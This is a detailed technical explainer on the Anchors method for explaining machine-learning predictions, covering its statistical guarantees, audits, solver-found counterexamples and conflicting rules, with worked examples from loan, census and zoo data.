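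This differs from the share of accepted rules that are bad. Suppose we test 1,000 rules, of which 100 meet the threshold and 900 fall just short of it. If the test wrongly accepts 5 percent of the 900, it accepts 45 bad rules. Even if it also accepts all 100 good ones, 45 of the 145 accepted rules, or 31 percent, are bad. So a user given an anchor can't conclude that it has a 95 percent chance of meeting the threshold without knowing what kinds of rules the search tested.

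The guarantee also depends on the model and D staying the same. If the lender retrains the model, or a recession changes who applies for loans, the old precision no longer holds. Precision is an average over D, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any single input.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to the rule's size or coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for the largest coverage, but claim only that beam search is more likely than greedy search to find a rule with higher coverage. They don't bound how far the returned rule's coverage may fall short of the best rule's. The coverage figure is also an estimate, and δ doesn't apply to it. This matters little in practice, because with the 10,000 inputs that the Alibi library uses by default, an estimated coverage of 5 percent is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points.

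### Ranking a rule and accepting it

The search relies on two separate statistical statements that both use the symbol δ. The first is about ranking rules, and says that in each round, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule the search keeps has a precision no more than ε below that of the least precise rule in the true top B. The second is about accepting a rule, and compares the rule's precision with τ.

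The ranking statement doesn't involve τ. If the best candidate in a round has a precision of 0.60, the search can keep a rule with a precision of 0.50 and still satisfy the statement at ε = 0.1. If the best has a precision of 0.97, the search can keep a rule with 0.87. The acceptance test should then reject that rule, and the search will continue adding conditions. A ranking error therefore tends to make the final rule longer and narrower than necessary, while an acceptance error produces a rule that isn't an anchor.

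Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's proof for ranking covers one run of their algorithm on one set of arms. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) defines this kind of guarantee for the case with no tolerance. A strategy is δ-PAC if, whatever the arms' true distributions, it returns the correct set of m best arms with probability at least 1 − δ. Anchors makes such a selection in every round, and the candidates in later rounds depend on which rules survived the earlier ones.

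Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the choice in their greedy version is near-optimal with high probability "for each step". They don't prove a theorem about the rule that the whole search returns.

### How errors add up over a run

In the 2018 paper's outline of the beam search, each round tests all B surviving rules against τ with the same δ. With B = 10, three rounds can involve 30 tests. If a rule just below the threshold has a chance δ of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one such rule passes is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ for m rules:

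| Rules just below the threshold | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% |

This is close to a worst case, because most rules that miss the threshold are far below it. At these settings, a rule can be accepted after 59 matches in a row. The chance of such a run is 0.2 percent for a rule with a precision of 0.90, and about 4 in 100 million for one with a precision of 0.75. The errors add up only when the search tests many rules with precisions of, say, 0.93 or 0.94.

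When a bad rule passes, pruning by coverage can make the mistake permanent. Suppose a rule with a precision of 0.94 and a coverage of 0.30 passes by luck in the first round, and the best genuine anchor has two conditions and a coverage of 0.25. The search will discard the genuine anchor without testing it because its coverage is lower.

Repeated checking is a further source of error, even for a single rule. The usual bound assumes a single check, but the acceptance test runs again after each new draw. Suppose a rule's precision is just below 0.95. It has a 4.8 percent chance of passing at the 59th draw, which requires all 59 inputs to match. If exactly one of the 59 fails, the rule can still pass at the 113th draw, provided that all the later inputs match. This adds 0.9 percentage points, bringing the total to 5.8 percent, and later checks add more. The ranking step avoids this problem because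 its bounds widen with the number of steps.

The standard remedy for both problems is to divide δ among all the tests. For 30 tests and a total δ of 0.05, each test would use 0.05/30. A rule with perfect precision would then need 125 draws to pass instead of 59.

Seldon's Alibi library has a correction of this kind, which divides δ by 1 + (B − 1) × F, where B is the beam width and F is the number of available conditions. With B = 10 and F = 12, the divisor is 109, close to the maximum of 120 tests that such a search could run. With the default B = 1, the divisor is 1, so there is no correction, although a greedy search still tests one rule in every round. The correction also doesn't account for checking the same rule more than once.

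Alibi's margin of 0.05 below the threshold has a larger effect. Seldon documents the constraint for tabular data as a precision of at least the threshold with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is 0.1 by default. In the code, a rule with 100 draws passes if at least 96 match. If exactly 95 match, the code draws another 100 and accepts the rule if at least 190 of the 200 match. A rule with a true precision of 0.93 passes this test about 20 percent of the time, and one with 0.94 about 35 percent of the time, both well above the documented 10 percent. A rule with a precision of 0.90 passes only about 3 percent of the time, so the test gives reasonable protection against rules that bad. Someone who wants assurance of 0.95 could set the threshold at about 0.99, since Seldon's tabular explainer has no setting for the margin.

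The acceptance test in Alibi also starts from the draws collected in the ranking step. This saves queries, but a rule that ranked first partly by luck keeps those lucky draws in the test. Suppose ten candidates all have a precision of 0.93 and 100 draws each. There is an 83 percent chance that the one with the most matches has at least 96, in which case the code would accept it. The ranking step usually draws more than 100 inputs for rules this close together, which makes such flukes rarer. Testing the winner on fresh draws would remove this bias.

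The published results don't show how much these errors matter. In the simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average precision on real test records was below 0.95 for two of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and between 0.95 and 0.97 for five others. With averages that close to the threshold, some individual anchors were very probably below it. But the real records came from a different distribution than the composite records used in the search, so the shortfall could come from that difference, from testing errors or from both.

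### Where the exceptions can be

Even if an anchor's precision really is 0.95, the 5 percent of cases where the model's prediction differs can lie anywhere the rule applies, including right beside the instance. Suppose an applicant earns $62,000 and asks for a loan of $20,000. The model approves everyone who earns over $60,000, except people who ask for between $20,001 and $21,000, who are 5 percent of that group. The rule {income over $60,000} is then an anchor with a precision of 0.95, but the model will reject this applicant if they ask for one dollar more.

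This can happen because the sampler for tables takes the free values from randomly chosen records, whether or not they resemble the instance. An anchor is a local explanation in the sense that it covers only part of the input space, but this doesn't imply that the prediction is stable under small changes.

The exceptions can also fall on one group of people. If a group makes up a share s of the inputs that satisfy the rule, the rule can be wrong for up to (1 − τ)/s of that group, or for all of it if s is no more than 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95:

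| Group's share of the inputs under the rule | Highest possible error rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

For example, a rule for approval may cover 10,000 applicants, 400 of them over 70. If the model rejects all 400 and approves everyone else, the precision is 0.96. The rule doesn't include age, and a reader couldn't detect the problem from its precision or coverage. An analyst who suspects it can compute the precision separately for each age group, but has to choose the groups first. When a logical description of the model is available, a solver can search for exceptions directly.

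### Can an anchor rule out any behavior?

In the result by Günther and colleagues, anchors are uninformative about deep decision trees because the exceptions can be anywhere. Their formal definition of "informative" starts with F, the class of all models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Knowing the prediction for the instance narrows F to F_predict, the models that give this prediction. The explanation then narrows F_predict to F_explain, the models for which the explanation is also valid.

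Almost any explanation rules out at least one model, so Günther and colleagues ask for more. Let S be a random sample of n other inputs, and let F|S be the set of all patterns of outputs that models in F can produce on S. An explanation is informative for samples of size n if

P(F_explain|S ≠ F_predict|S) > 0

This is a weak requirement, since any chance of excluding one pattern in one small region satisfies it. An explanation that only repeats the prediction doesn't meet it, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

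For trees of unlimited depth, only anchors with a precision of exactly 1 meet this condition. If the user knows a limit on the depth, anchors of any precision meet the condition for large enough samples. The theorem assumes numerical features whose distribution has a positive density, so each individual point has probability zero.

An anchor can have a precision of 0.95 even if the model gives the opposite prediction for any 1,000 other inputs that satisfy it. A deep enough tree can do this by putting each of those inputs in its own tiny box, as long as the boxes together hold less than 5 percent of the probability among inputs that satisfy the anchor. One more region with the opposite prediction brings the exceptions to exactly 5 percent.

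A tree of depth 1, by contrast, makes a single cut. If an anchor for such a tree has a precision of 0.95, all the exceptions must lie on the far side of that cut rather than being scattered among the other inputs. Perfect precision also makes an anchor informative, but it is hard to use in practice. A finite number of draws can show that a precision is probably above 0.99, but not that it is exactly 1. An anchor found by sampling is therefore uninformative unless the user knows something more about the model, such as its depth. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users this kind of information along with the explanation.

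Günther and colleagues show that the negative result also holds for any finite number of non-overlapping anchors, because a deep enough tree can satisfy each of them by adjusting small regions. The result assumes that the user receives the true precision, so it doesn't depend on sampling error. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they replaced an earlier definition of "informative" based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Every explanation that is informative under the old definition is also informative under the new one, so the negative results are now stronger.

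An average rate does tell the user something about the model. The proof doesn't contradict this, because the tree in the proof is chosen after the sample is known. If the tree is fixed in advance, a random sample of 1,000 inputs that satisfy the rule will contain between 30 and 70 exceptions more than 99 percent of the time. The sample could consist entirely of exceptions, but the probability of that is 0.05¹⁰⁰⁰. The definition counts only what the user can exclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave an extension to high-probability arguments for future work.

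The objection holds for users who care about averages, such as an auditor forecasting next month's decisions, but not for the applicant who asked for $20,000 and wants to know about $20,500. The applicant's question is about one small region, and an average over a much larger region doesn't answer it.

The assumption of continuous features also matters. In the loan model with three yes-or-no features and eight equally likely inputs, {high income} has a precision of 0.75 and covers four inputs. Exactly one of those four is therefore an exception, so the anchor rules out every pattern with two exceptions. This model has no equivalent of the tiny boxes in the proof. Tables with many columns are closer to the continuous case because they have so many possible inputs that a small percentage of them can produce almost any pattern on a realistic sample.

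### Measuring faithfulness from a sample

Someone who didn't run the search may want to check an anchor's precision on other data. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures for this. Sufficiency is the probability that an input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction as the instance. For anchors, this is precision measured on the real inputs that satisfy the rule, not on composites. Consistency is the probability that an input that received the same explanation as the instance also gets the same prediction.

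One of their examples shows the difference. They explained a low-income prediction for a man in the adult census data twice, with precision thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Test records that satisfy the anchor | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Test records that received the same anchor | 2,364 | 53 |
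| Consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The anchor found with the lower threshold does almost as well on real records and applies to more than four times as many of them. The anchor found with the higher threshold includes a condition on "fnlwgt", a statistical weight that the census assigns to each record. Consistency is perfect for both, but for the stricter anchor it is calculated from only 53 records.

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate either measure for a whole set of explanations from a sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations. For sufficiency, they take each input, find the other inputs in the sample that satisfy its explanation, and compute the share with the same prediction. They then average these shares, counting an explanation as 0 if it applies to no other input in the sample.

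This rule makes the estimate cautious, and sometimes far too low. Dasgupta and colleagues compared four ways of highlighting words in film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews and a linear classifier:

| What the explanation highlights | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
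| All the words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting all the words has a sufficiency of 1 by definition, because a review with exactly the same words gets the same prediction from this classifier. But it scored 0 because no two reviews in the sample had the same words. The 0.61 for anchors is therefore not an average precision comparable with 0.95, since both real exceptions and anchors whose words appear in no other sampled review lower it. The order of the methods is more useful, and it is plausible that anchors did better than an arbitrary word and worse than a method with access to the classifier's coefficients.

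The amount of data needed grows with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explanations, so the true score was exactly 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, each with its own explanation, they needed 4,300 records before the estimate reached 0.9. If every input has its own explanation, no amount of data is enough. They prove that two explanation methods can look identical on every finite sample even though one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5.

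Scores also change with the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult dataset into two groups with different proportions of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in one group, at 0.934, but SHAP was ahead in the other, at 0.885. They advise checking an explanation method on the population where it will be applied before using it.

### Auditing a provider who may cheat

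An outsider's task is harder if the company providing the explanations has a reason to mislead. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who receives a random sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations and can't ask for anything else. Rejected job applicants who pool their letters would be in this position.

In this audit, an explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple model that should match the real model there. For an anchor on numerical data, the region is a box and the simple model always returns the instance's prediction. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the two models disagree, so for anchors it is 1 minus the precision. The auditor chooses an acceptable loss γ and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. With γ = 0.05, this is the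 share of anchors with a precision of 0.95 or less.

The difficulty of the audit depends mainly on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality, λ, the probability that an input falls in the smallest region any explanation uses. For anchors, this is the smallest coverage. They prove that the auditor needs a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ. With substantially fewer inputs, every auditing method has some model and set of box-shaped explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order, by splitting the inputs into two parts and checking the explanations from one part against the predictions in the other.

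A rough calculation shows what this means for anchors. Even a rule with no exceptions needs 59 matching inputs before we can put its precision above 0.95 with a 5 percent chance of error. The auditor can't choose the inputs, so the sample must be large enough to contain 59 that happen to satisfy the rule:

| Coverage of the rule | Sample needed for 59 inputs under the rule |
|---|---|
| 28.4% (average for boosted trees, lending data) | about 210 |
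| 4.8% (average for boosted trees, recidivism data) | about 1,230 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 |
| One in a million | 59 million |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore consider anchors auditable for tables with few features, but they expect auditing to fail for images. Hardly any real photograph contains the exact patches of another, so coverage among real photographs is close to zero, regardless of the coverage among the composite images used in the search. Their lower bound describes the hardest cases, and many sets of anchors will be easier to check, but an auditor who suspects cheating has to plan for the hardest cases.

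A provider could pass such an audit without being trustworthy. Several anchors can be valid for one prediction, and the provider could report only the least embarrassing one. If race and postcode were each enough to determine a rejection, it could publish only the postcode rules, all of which would have high precision.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing in complex settings requires an independent party with more access to the model. For anchors, letting the auditor query the model on inputs of their choice would already help a great deal. The auditor could write the rule's values into other records and submit those. Checking a rule that covers one input in a million would then take 59 queries instead of 59 million records. The auditor and the provider would first have to agree on which records to alter, because the rule's precision depends on that choice.

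## Do anchors hold over the whole input space?

Most of the anchors that researchers have checked do not hold over the whole input space, if a single exception counts as a failure. The Anchors algorithm tests a rule on a sample of inputs, so it can miss exceptions. If we have a complete description of the model, we can search for exceptions with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist.

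Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, built this kind of check for boosted trees. They give the solver three groups of constraints:

1. The model. For each path through each tree, one constraint fixes the tree's output for inputs that follow that path. Others add the outputs up into a score for each class.
2. The rule. Every feature in the anchor keeps the instance's value.
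3. A different prediction. At least one other class scores as high as the predicted class.

Any solution is a counterexample, an input that satisfies the rule but can get another prediction. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the rule holds for every possible input. Checking a rule takes one call to the solver. On four of the five datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues used, a call took less than 0.2 seconds on average, and on the fifth it took 1.33 seconds. They consider the check suitable for small and medium-sized models.

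### The pit viper and the toad

The example is a toy model that sorts the animals in a zoo dataset into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree tests one condition. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
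| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The input for a pit viper is "yes" for tail, backbone and venom, and "no" for hair, milk, teeth and fins. The model predicts "reptile", which scores 0.0290, because every other class has a negative score. For this prediction, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins".

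The toad in the same dataset also satisfies all four conditions. But it has no tail and no venom, so "amphibian" gets 0.0079, "reptile" gets −0.0445, and the model predicts "amphibian".

The toad belongs to a larger group of exceptions than a threshold of 0.95 is meant to allow. Birds also satisfy the rule, since they have no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but this model labels any animal with feathers and no milk a bird. If more than one test input in twenty has feathers, the rule's precision is below 0.95. Of the 32 combinations of answers to the seven questions that satisfy the rule, only 3 give "reptile", so the precision would be 3/32 if all combinations were equally likely. The rule also includes conditions on hair and teeth, which no tree uses. The example therefore probably shows a failed search as well as the gap between "almost always" and "always".

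Ignatiev and colleagues also repair rules like this one. They drop unnecessary features one at a time, as for any abductive explanation, but try features outside the anchor first to keep more of the anchor. For the pit viper, the result is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail". These conditions give each of the other six classes its lower score, and all six scores are below −0.0445, the lowest possible reptile score. Venom is therefore unnecessary, although it is the only feature in the reptile tree. We could also keep venom and drop the tail, because the reptile score with venom is 0.0290, which is higher than the highest possible amphibian score.

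Exact explanations can also be short. For a bear, "milk" is enough, since no other class can reach 0.3615.

### How many anchors have a counterexample

For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3. They used the three datasets from the 2018 paper and two more, compas (criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending) and german (credit applicants). They explained every distinct record in each dataset (from 778 records in compas to 5,579 in adult) and passed each explanation to the solver.

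| Dataset | Features | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME sets with a counterexample | Average anchor length | Average length of the smallest exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 11 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German | 21 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

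The remaining anchors hold for every input. Almost all of them are also minimal, since the solver could shorten at most 1.7 percent of the anchors in any dataset.

More anchors have a counterexample in datasets where the gap between the average anchor and the smallest exact set (the last two columns) is larger. The gap grows from 0.1 features in lending, through adult, compas and recidivism, to 4.1 in german. In the german data, an exact explanation needs about six features on average and an anchor has about two, so most of these anchors are too small to be exact, whichever features they contain. Anchors stops adding conditions to a rule once it is precise enough on the test inputs, which usually happens before the rule is exact.

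The LIME column looks better than it should because of how the sizes of LIME's sets were chosen. LIME gives every feature a weight, so Ignatiev and colleagues had to decide how many features to keep, and they used the size of an exact explanation for the same record. On the german data, LIME's sets therefore averaged 9.0 features, about four times as many as the anchors, and fixing more features leaves fewer inputs on which an explanation can fail. The comparison is fairest on lending, where the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same length, and Anchors does much better than LIME there. LIME's sets also contained unnecessary features more often, in up to 20.6 percent of cases (compas).

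### How many exceptions there are

A counterexample proves that a rule has an exception, but it doesn't show how many exceptions there are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues counted them in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. Their measure is the fraction of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the instance. This is the rule's precision when all combinations of feature values are equally likely.

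Narodytska and colleagues applied the method to binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every signal between neurons is either 1 or −1. Each neuron effectively counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a cutoff, so the whole network can be written exactly as a logical formula. The formula for the adult network has about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting isn't feasible even for small models, so they used a program that estimates the counts. At their settings, the program guarantees only that an estimate is usually within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, but they cite tests in which the typical error was about 4 percent.

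They ran Anchors on 300 inputs from each dataset with a threshold of 0.95. The precision that Anchors reported averaged over 0.99. The count was much lower:

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs under the rule | Average gap, inputs close to the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

A gap of 0.34 means about a third of the possible inputs that satisfy a typical anchor for adult get a different prediction. For the last column, Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. This restriction narrows the gap considerably for adult but hardly at all for recidivism, so the exceptions for recidivism also occur among inputs close to the instance.

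Their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that Anchors estimates "precisions that are unrealistically high" for several datasets, because Anchors' estimate and the count describe different populations. Anchors estimated precision on inputs built from real records, while the count gave a married man recorded as "wife" the same weight as any ordinary person. An estimate can be accurate for the first population and far off for the second. In Izza and colleagues' check of decision trees, most of the shortfall on the adult data disappeared once Anchors sampled from the distribution used in the count.

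### Ruling out impossible inputs

A solver will accept an unmarried husband as a counterexample unless a constraint forbids it. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract such constraints from the training data. For each value of each feature, such as "married", they search for short if-then rules that predict it from the other features without exception in the data. One such rule is "If relationship is husband, then status is married". They keep rules with up to five conditions, which gives almost 2,000 rules per dataset on average.

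Their simplified income model shows how a constraint can rescue an explanation:

- If the person is married, predict $50,000 or more.
- Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
- Otherwise, predict $50,000 or more.

For a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", the model predicts less than $50,000. Fixing his sex and relationship isn't enough to guarantee this prediction, because the solver can change it by making him married. If the extracted rules include "if male and not in family, then separated", the married version is excluded and the two features are enough.

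Constraints can only help an explanation in this test. They remove counterexamples and never add any. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues measured the size of the effect on 62 versions of 24 datasets, with three kinds of model. The table gives the average share of explanations that hold for every allowed input:

| Explanation | Model | All inputs allowed | Impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
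| Anchors | Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Anchors | Binarized networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |
| LIME | Decision lists | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| LIME | Boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| LIME | Binarized networks | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | Decision lists | 49.5% | 91.7% |
| SHAP | Boosted trees | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| SHAP | Binarized networks | 58.9% | 95.0% |

About two-thirds of the anchors that failed the first test passed the second, meaning that every counterexample to them broke at least one extracted rule. SHAP probably led largely because its sets were long, since they contained every feature whose weight favored the prediction, however small the weight.

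The same constraints also shorten exact explanations. For boosted trees on the adult data, the smallest exact explanations fell from 5.0 features to 2.8 on average. Much of the difference in length between exact explanations and anchors therefore comes from covering combinations of feature values that no real person has.

But the constraints also exclude some real people. The rule about separated men comes from a table of six people with only one man who is not in a family, and many such men have never married. The rules from the full datasets are much more accurate, and each holds on average for about 99 percent of records held back from the extraction. But a dataset has almost 2,000 rules, and an input must satisfy all of them to count as possible. If each rule fails for 0.9 percent of new records, the average new record breaks about 18 rules. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual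 records, but the check ignores any person who breaks even one rule. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do poorly on held-out data. Their results with constraints are best read as an upper estimate of how many anchors are exact for real inputs, and their results without constraints as a lower estimate.

### What "do not matter" promises

The dispute over these results began with the 2018 paper's claim that an anchor fixes the prediction locally and that changes to the instance's other feature values "do not matter". In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva takes this literally to mean that the features in the anchor are sufficient for the prediction, so every input that shares their values must get the same prediction. The solver finds counterexamples for more than 80 percent of the anchors in four of the five datasets, so on this reading the claim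 is false. Marques-Silva concludes that people should not use model-agnostic explanations where trust matters, because an explanation that leaves out critical features misleads its reader.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used strong wording in the title of their 2016 workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*. In the 2018 abstract they are more careful, putting "sufficient" in quotation marks and offering "high-probability guarantees". The Alibi documentation keeps both ideas, describing anchors as "locally sufficient conditions" that ensure a prediction "with a high degree of confidence".

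Defenders of Anchors can answer that the formal definition doesn't require a rule to hold over the whole input space. It requires only that the share of matching predictions under D reach the threshold τ, and Narodytska and colleagues, who are critical of the method, state it the same way. A rule with a precision of 0.95 can have exceptions, so finding one doesn't refute it. Defenders can add that many of the counterexamples describe people who could not exist.

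The 2019 solver results can't settle this disagreement, because they would look much the same whether a typical anchor failed on one input in a million or on one in three. By the model counts, exceptions make up roughly 13 to 34 percent of all possible inputs that satisfy the rule, so the sentence is wrong about the whole input space even if we read "do not matter" as "hardly ever matter".

Judging by the extracted constraints, the second part of the defense is correct for about two-thirds of the anchors that have counterexamples. Between 26 and 30 percent of all anchors still have a counterexample that breaks none of the constraints. These anchors may still meet their threshold, since an anchor can have realistic exceptions too. The most direct evidence on the threshold is still the 2018 test on real records, where average precision was close to or above 0.95.

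Marques-Silva acknowledges that some inputs may be impossible and that the results improve with background knowledge. He still considers these explanations unlikely to make AI more trustworthy, and cites the model counts as support. The counts are weaker support than they seem, because they include the impossible inputs, which he concedes may not matter.

He is right about the sentence, but his test doesn't refute the definition. The difference matters most to people who see only the rule. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that nothing except the credit score mattered. The applicant will reasonably conclude that asking for a smaller loan is pointless, but an anchor doesn't justify that conclusion. The bank could accurately say that the model rejected at least 95 percent of the altered applications tested with a score this low.

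The strong wording is sometimes true. In the lending data, 97 percent of the anchors hold for every possible input, probably because the credit score alone decides so many of the model's predictions. But almost none of the anchors in the german data are exact, and nothing in the output of Anchors distinguishes them from the lending anchors.

### Anchors that contradict each other

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) also objects that one explanation can fit both a declined loan application and an approved one, which makes it "useless in practice". Any rule with a counterexample fits cases with different results, including the rule that fits both the pit viper and the toad. "Useless" is too strong for a rule that is right 95 percent of the time, at least if the goal is to forecast decisions. But a rule that also fits people who got the opposite result is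 a poor reason to give an applicant.

Two anchors can also contradict each other. Suppose one predicts that people who have never married earn $50,000 or less, and another predicts that people with a doctorate who work over 45 hours a week earn more. Both apply to someone who has never married, has a doctorate and works 50 hours a week. At least one must be wrong about this person, and a reader who has both anchors can't tell which. Some later methods exclude such contradictions by definition, a property called coherence.

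In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues recognized that this could happen but expected it to be unlikely. High precision does limit the problem. Every input that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them, so for rules A and B with different predictions,

P(both apply) ≤ (1 − prec(A)) · cov(A) + (1 − prec(B)) · cov(B)

This holds only if both precisions refer to real records that satisfy the rules. If both precisions are 0.95 and the rules cover 10 and 20 percent of people, at most 1.5 percent of people can satisfy both rules, so some overlap is still possible.

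Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, went looking for them. They repeated the 2018 experiments with the same three datasets and four kinds of model, and generated an anchor for every validation record. For each pair of anchors with opposite predictions, they asked a solver whether any input could satisfy both. They found overlapping pairs in all twelve combinations of dataset and model:

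| Model | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 87 pairs (0.31%) | 384 (2.47%) | 3,195 (4.03%) |
| Random forest | 65 (0.25%) | 207 (1.18%) | 2,534 (3.27%) |
| Logistic regression | 735 (7.81%) | 54 (9.38%) | 2,788 (7.86%) |
| Neural network | 150 (0.52%) | 66 (1.07%) | 3,212 (3.61%) |

The percentages are shares of all pairs of anchors with opposite predictions. Each anchor belongs to many such pairs, so even a small percentage can mean several overlaps per anchor. The boosted trees for the adult data have 565 anchors and 3,195 overlaps, so an anchor overlaps with about 11 others on average. For the random forest on the recidivism data, the average is below one.

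These results contradict the 2018 expectation less directly than they seem to. Ribeiro and colleagues expected few real cases to fall under two conflicting anchors, but Siala and colleagues counted pairs of rules for which such a case is logically possible, without measuring how often one occurs. Their constraints only keep the values of each feature consistent, so that a length of 17 can't also be over 30. They still allow impossible combinations of features, such as an unmarried husband, and some of the overlaps may contain only such inputs. Counting the validation records that satisfy two conflicting anchors would test the original expectation.

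Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have fewer overlaps and suggest that anchor quality depends on model quality. The lending data don't fit this pattern well. Logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy (83.5 percent, within 0.1 points of the random forest) but the highest share of overlapping pairs. Rule length could be another cause, because short, broad rules have more room to overlap than long, narrow ones.

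This check needs only the rules, unlike the search for counterexamples, so anyone can run it without access to the model. Two anchors can't overlap if they require incompatible values of some feature. The anchors quoted earlier pass this test in all three datasets because the opposing rules conflict on marital status (adult), prior convictions (recidivism) or credit score (lending). A company that plans to give customers anchors could first compare all the anchors this way and look for real customers in any overlap.

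## Can a fixed table of predictions give exact explanations?

Yes, but they are exact only for the rows in the table. The table records the model's predictions on a fixed set of inputs. A sample-based abductive explanation is an abductive explanation that has to hold only for these rows. Every row that shares the instance's values for the chosen features must have the same prediction, and dropping any feature must break this. We can check whether the rows agree by reading the table once, without a logical description of the model or any further queries. Létoffé and colleagues present these explanations as a rigorous alternative to those from tools such as Anchors.

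### Finding an explanation from the differences between rows

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues use a table with nine rows and five yes-or-no features. The instance to be explained is row 9, for which the model predicts 1. For each row with the other prediction, the last column lists the features whose values differ from those in row 9.

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | Prediction | Differs from row 9 in |
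|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D, E |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, E |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, D |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B, D, E |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (same prediction) |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (same prediction) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (the instance) |

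A rule that fixes D or E at row 9's value excludes row 1, because row 1 has a different value for both. The same holds for the other lists, so a set of features is enough for this table exactly when it contains at least one feature from every list. Such a set is called a hitting set.

Rows 2 and 3 each have only one feature on their lists, so every explanation must contain A and C. Including A also excludes row 4. The remaining lists are {D, E}, {B, D} and {B, D, E}. D is on all three, and without D we need both B and E. The table therefore gives exactly two abductive explanations for row 9, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}. The second is longer, but we can't drop any of its features.

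Some of the lists are contrastive explanations, which are sets of features whose values we can change to change the prediction, with no feature that could be left out. For example, changing B and D in row 9 gives row 5, for which the model predicts 0. Row 9 has four contrastive explanations: {A}, {C}, {B, D} and {D, E}. The lists for rows 4 and 6 don't count because each contains a shorter list.

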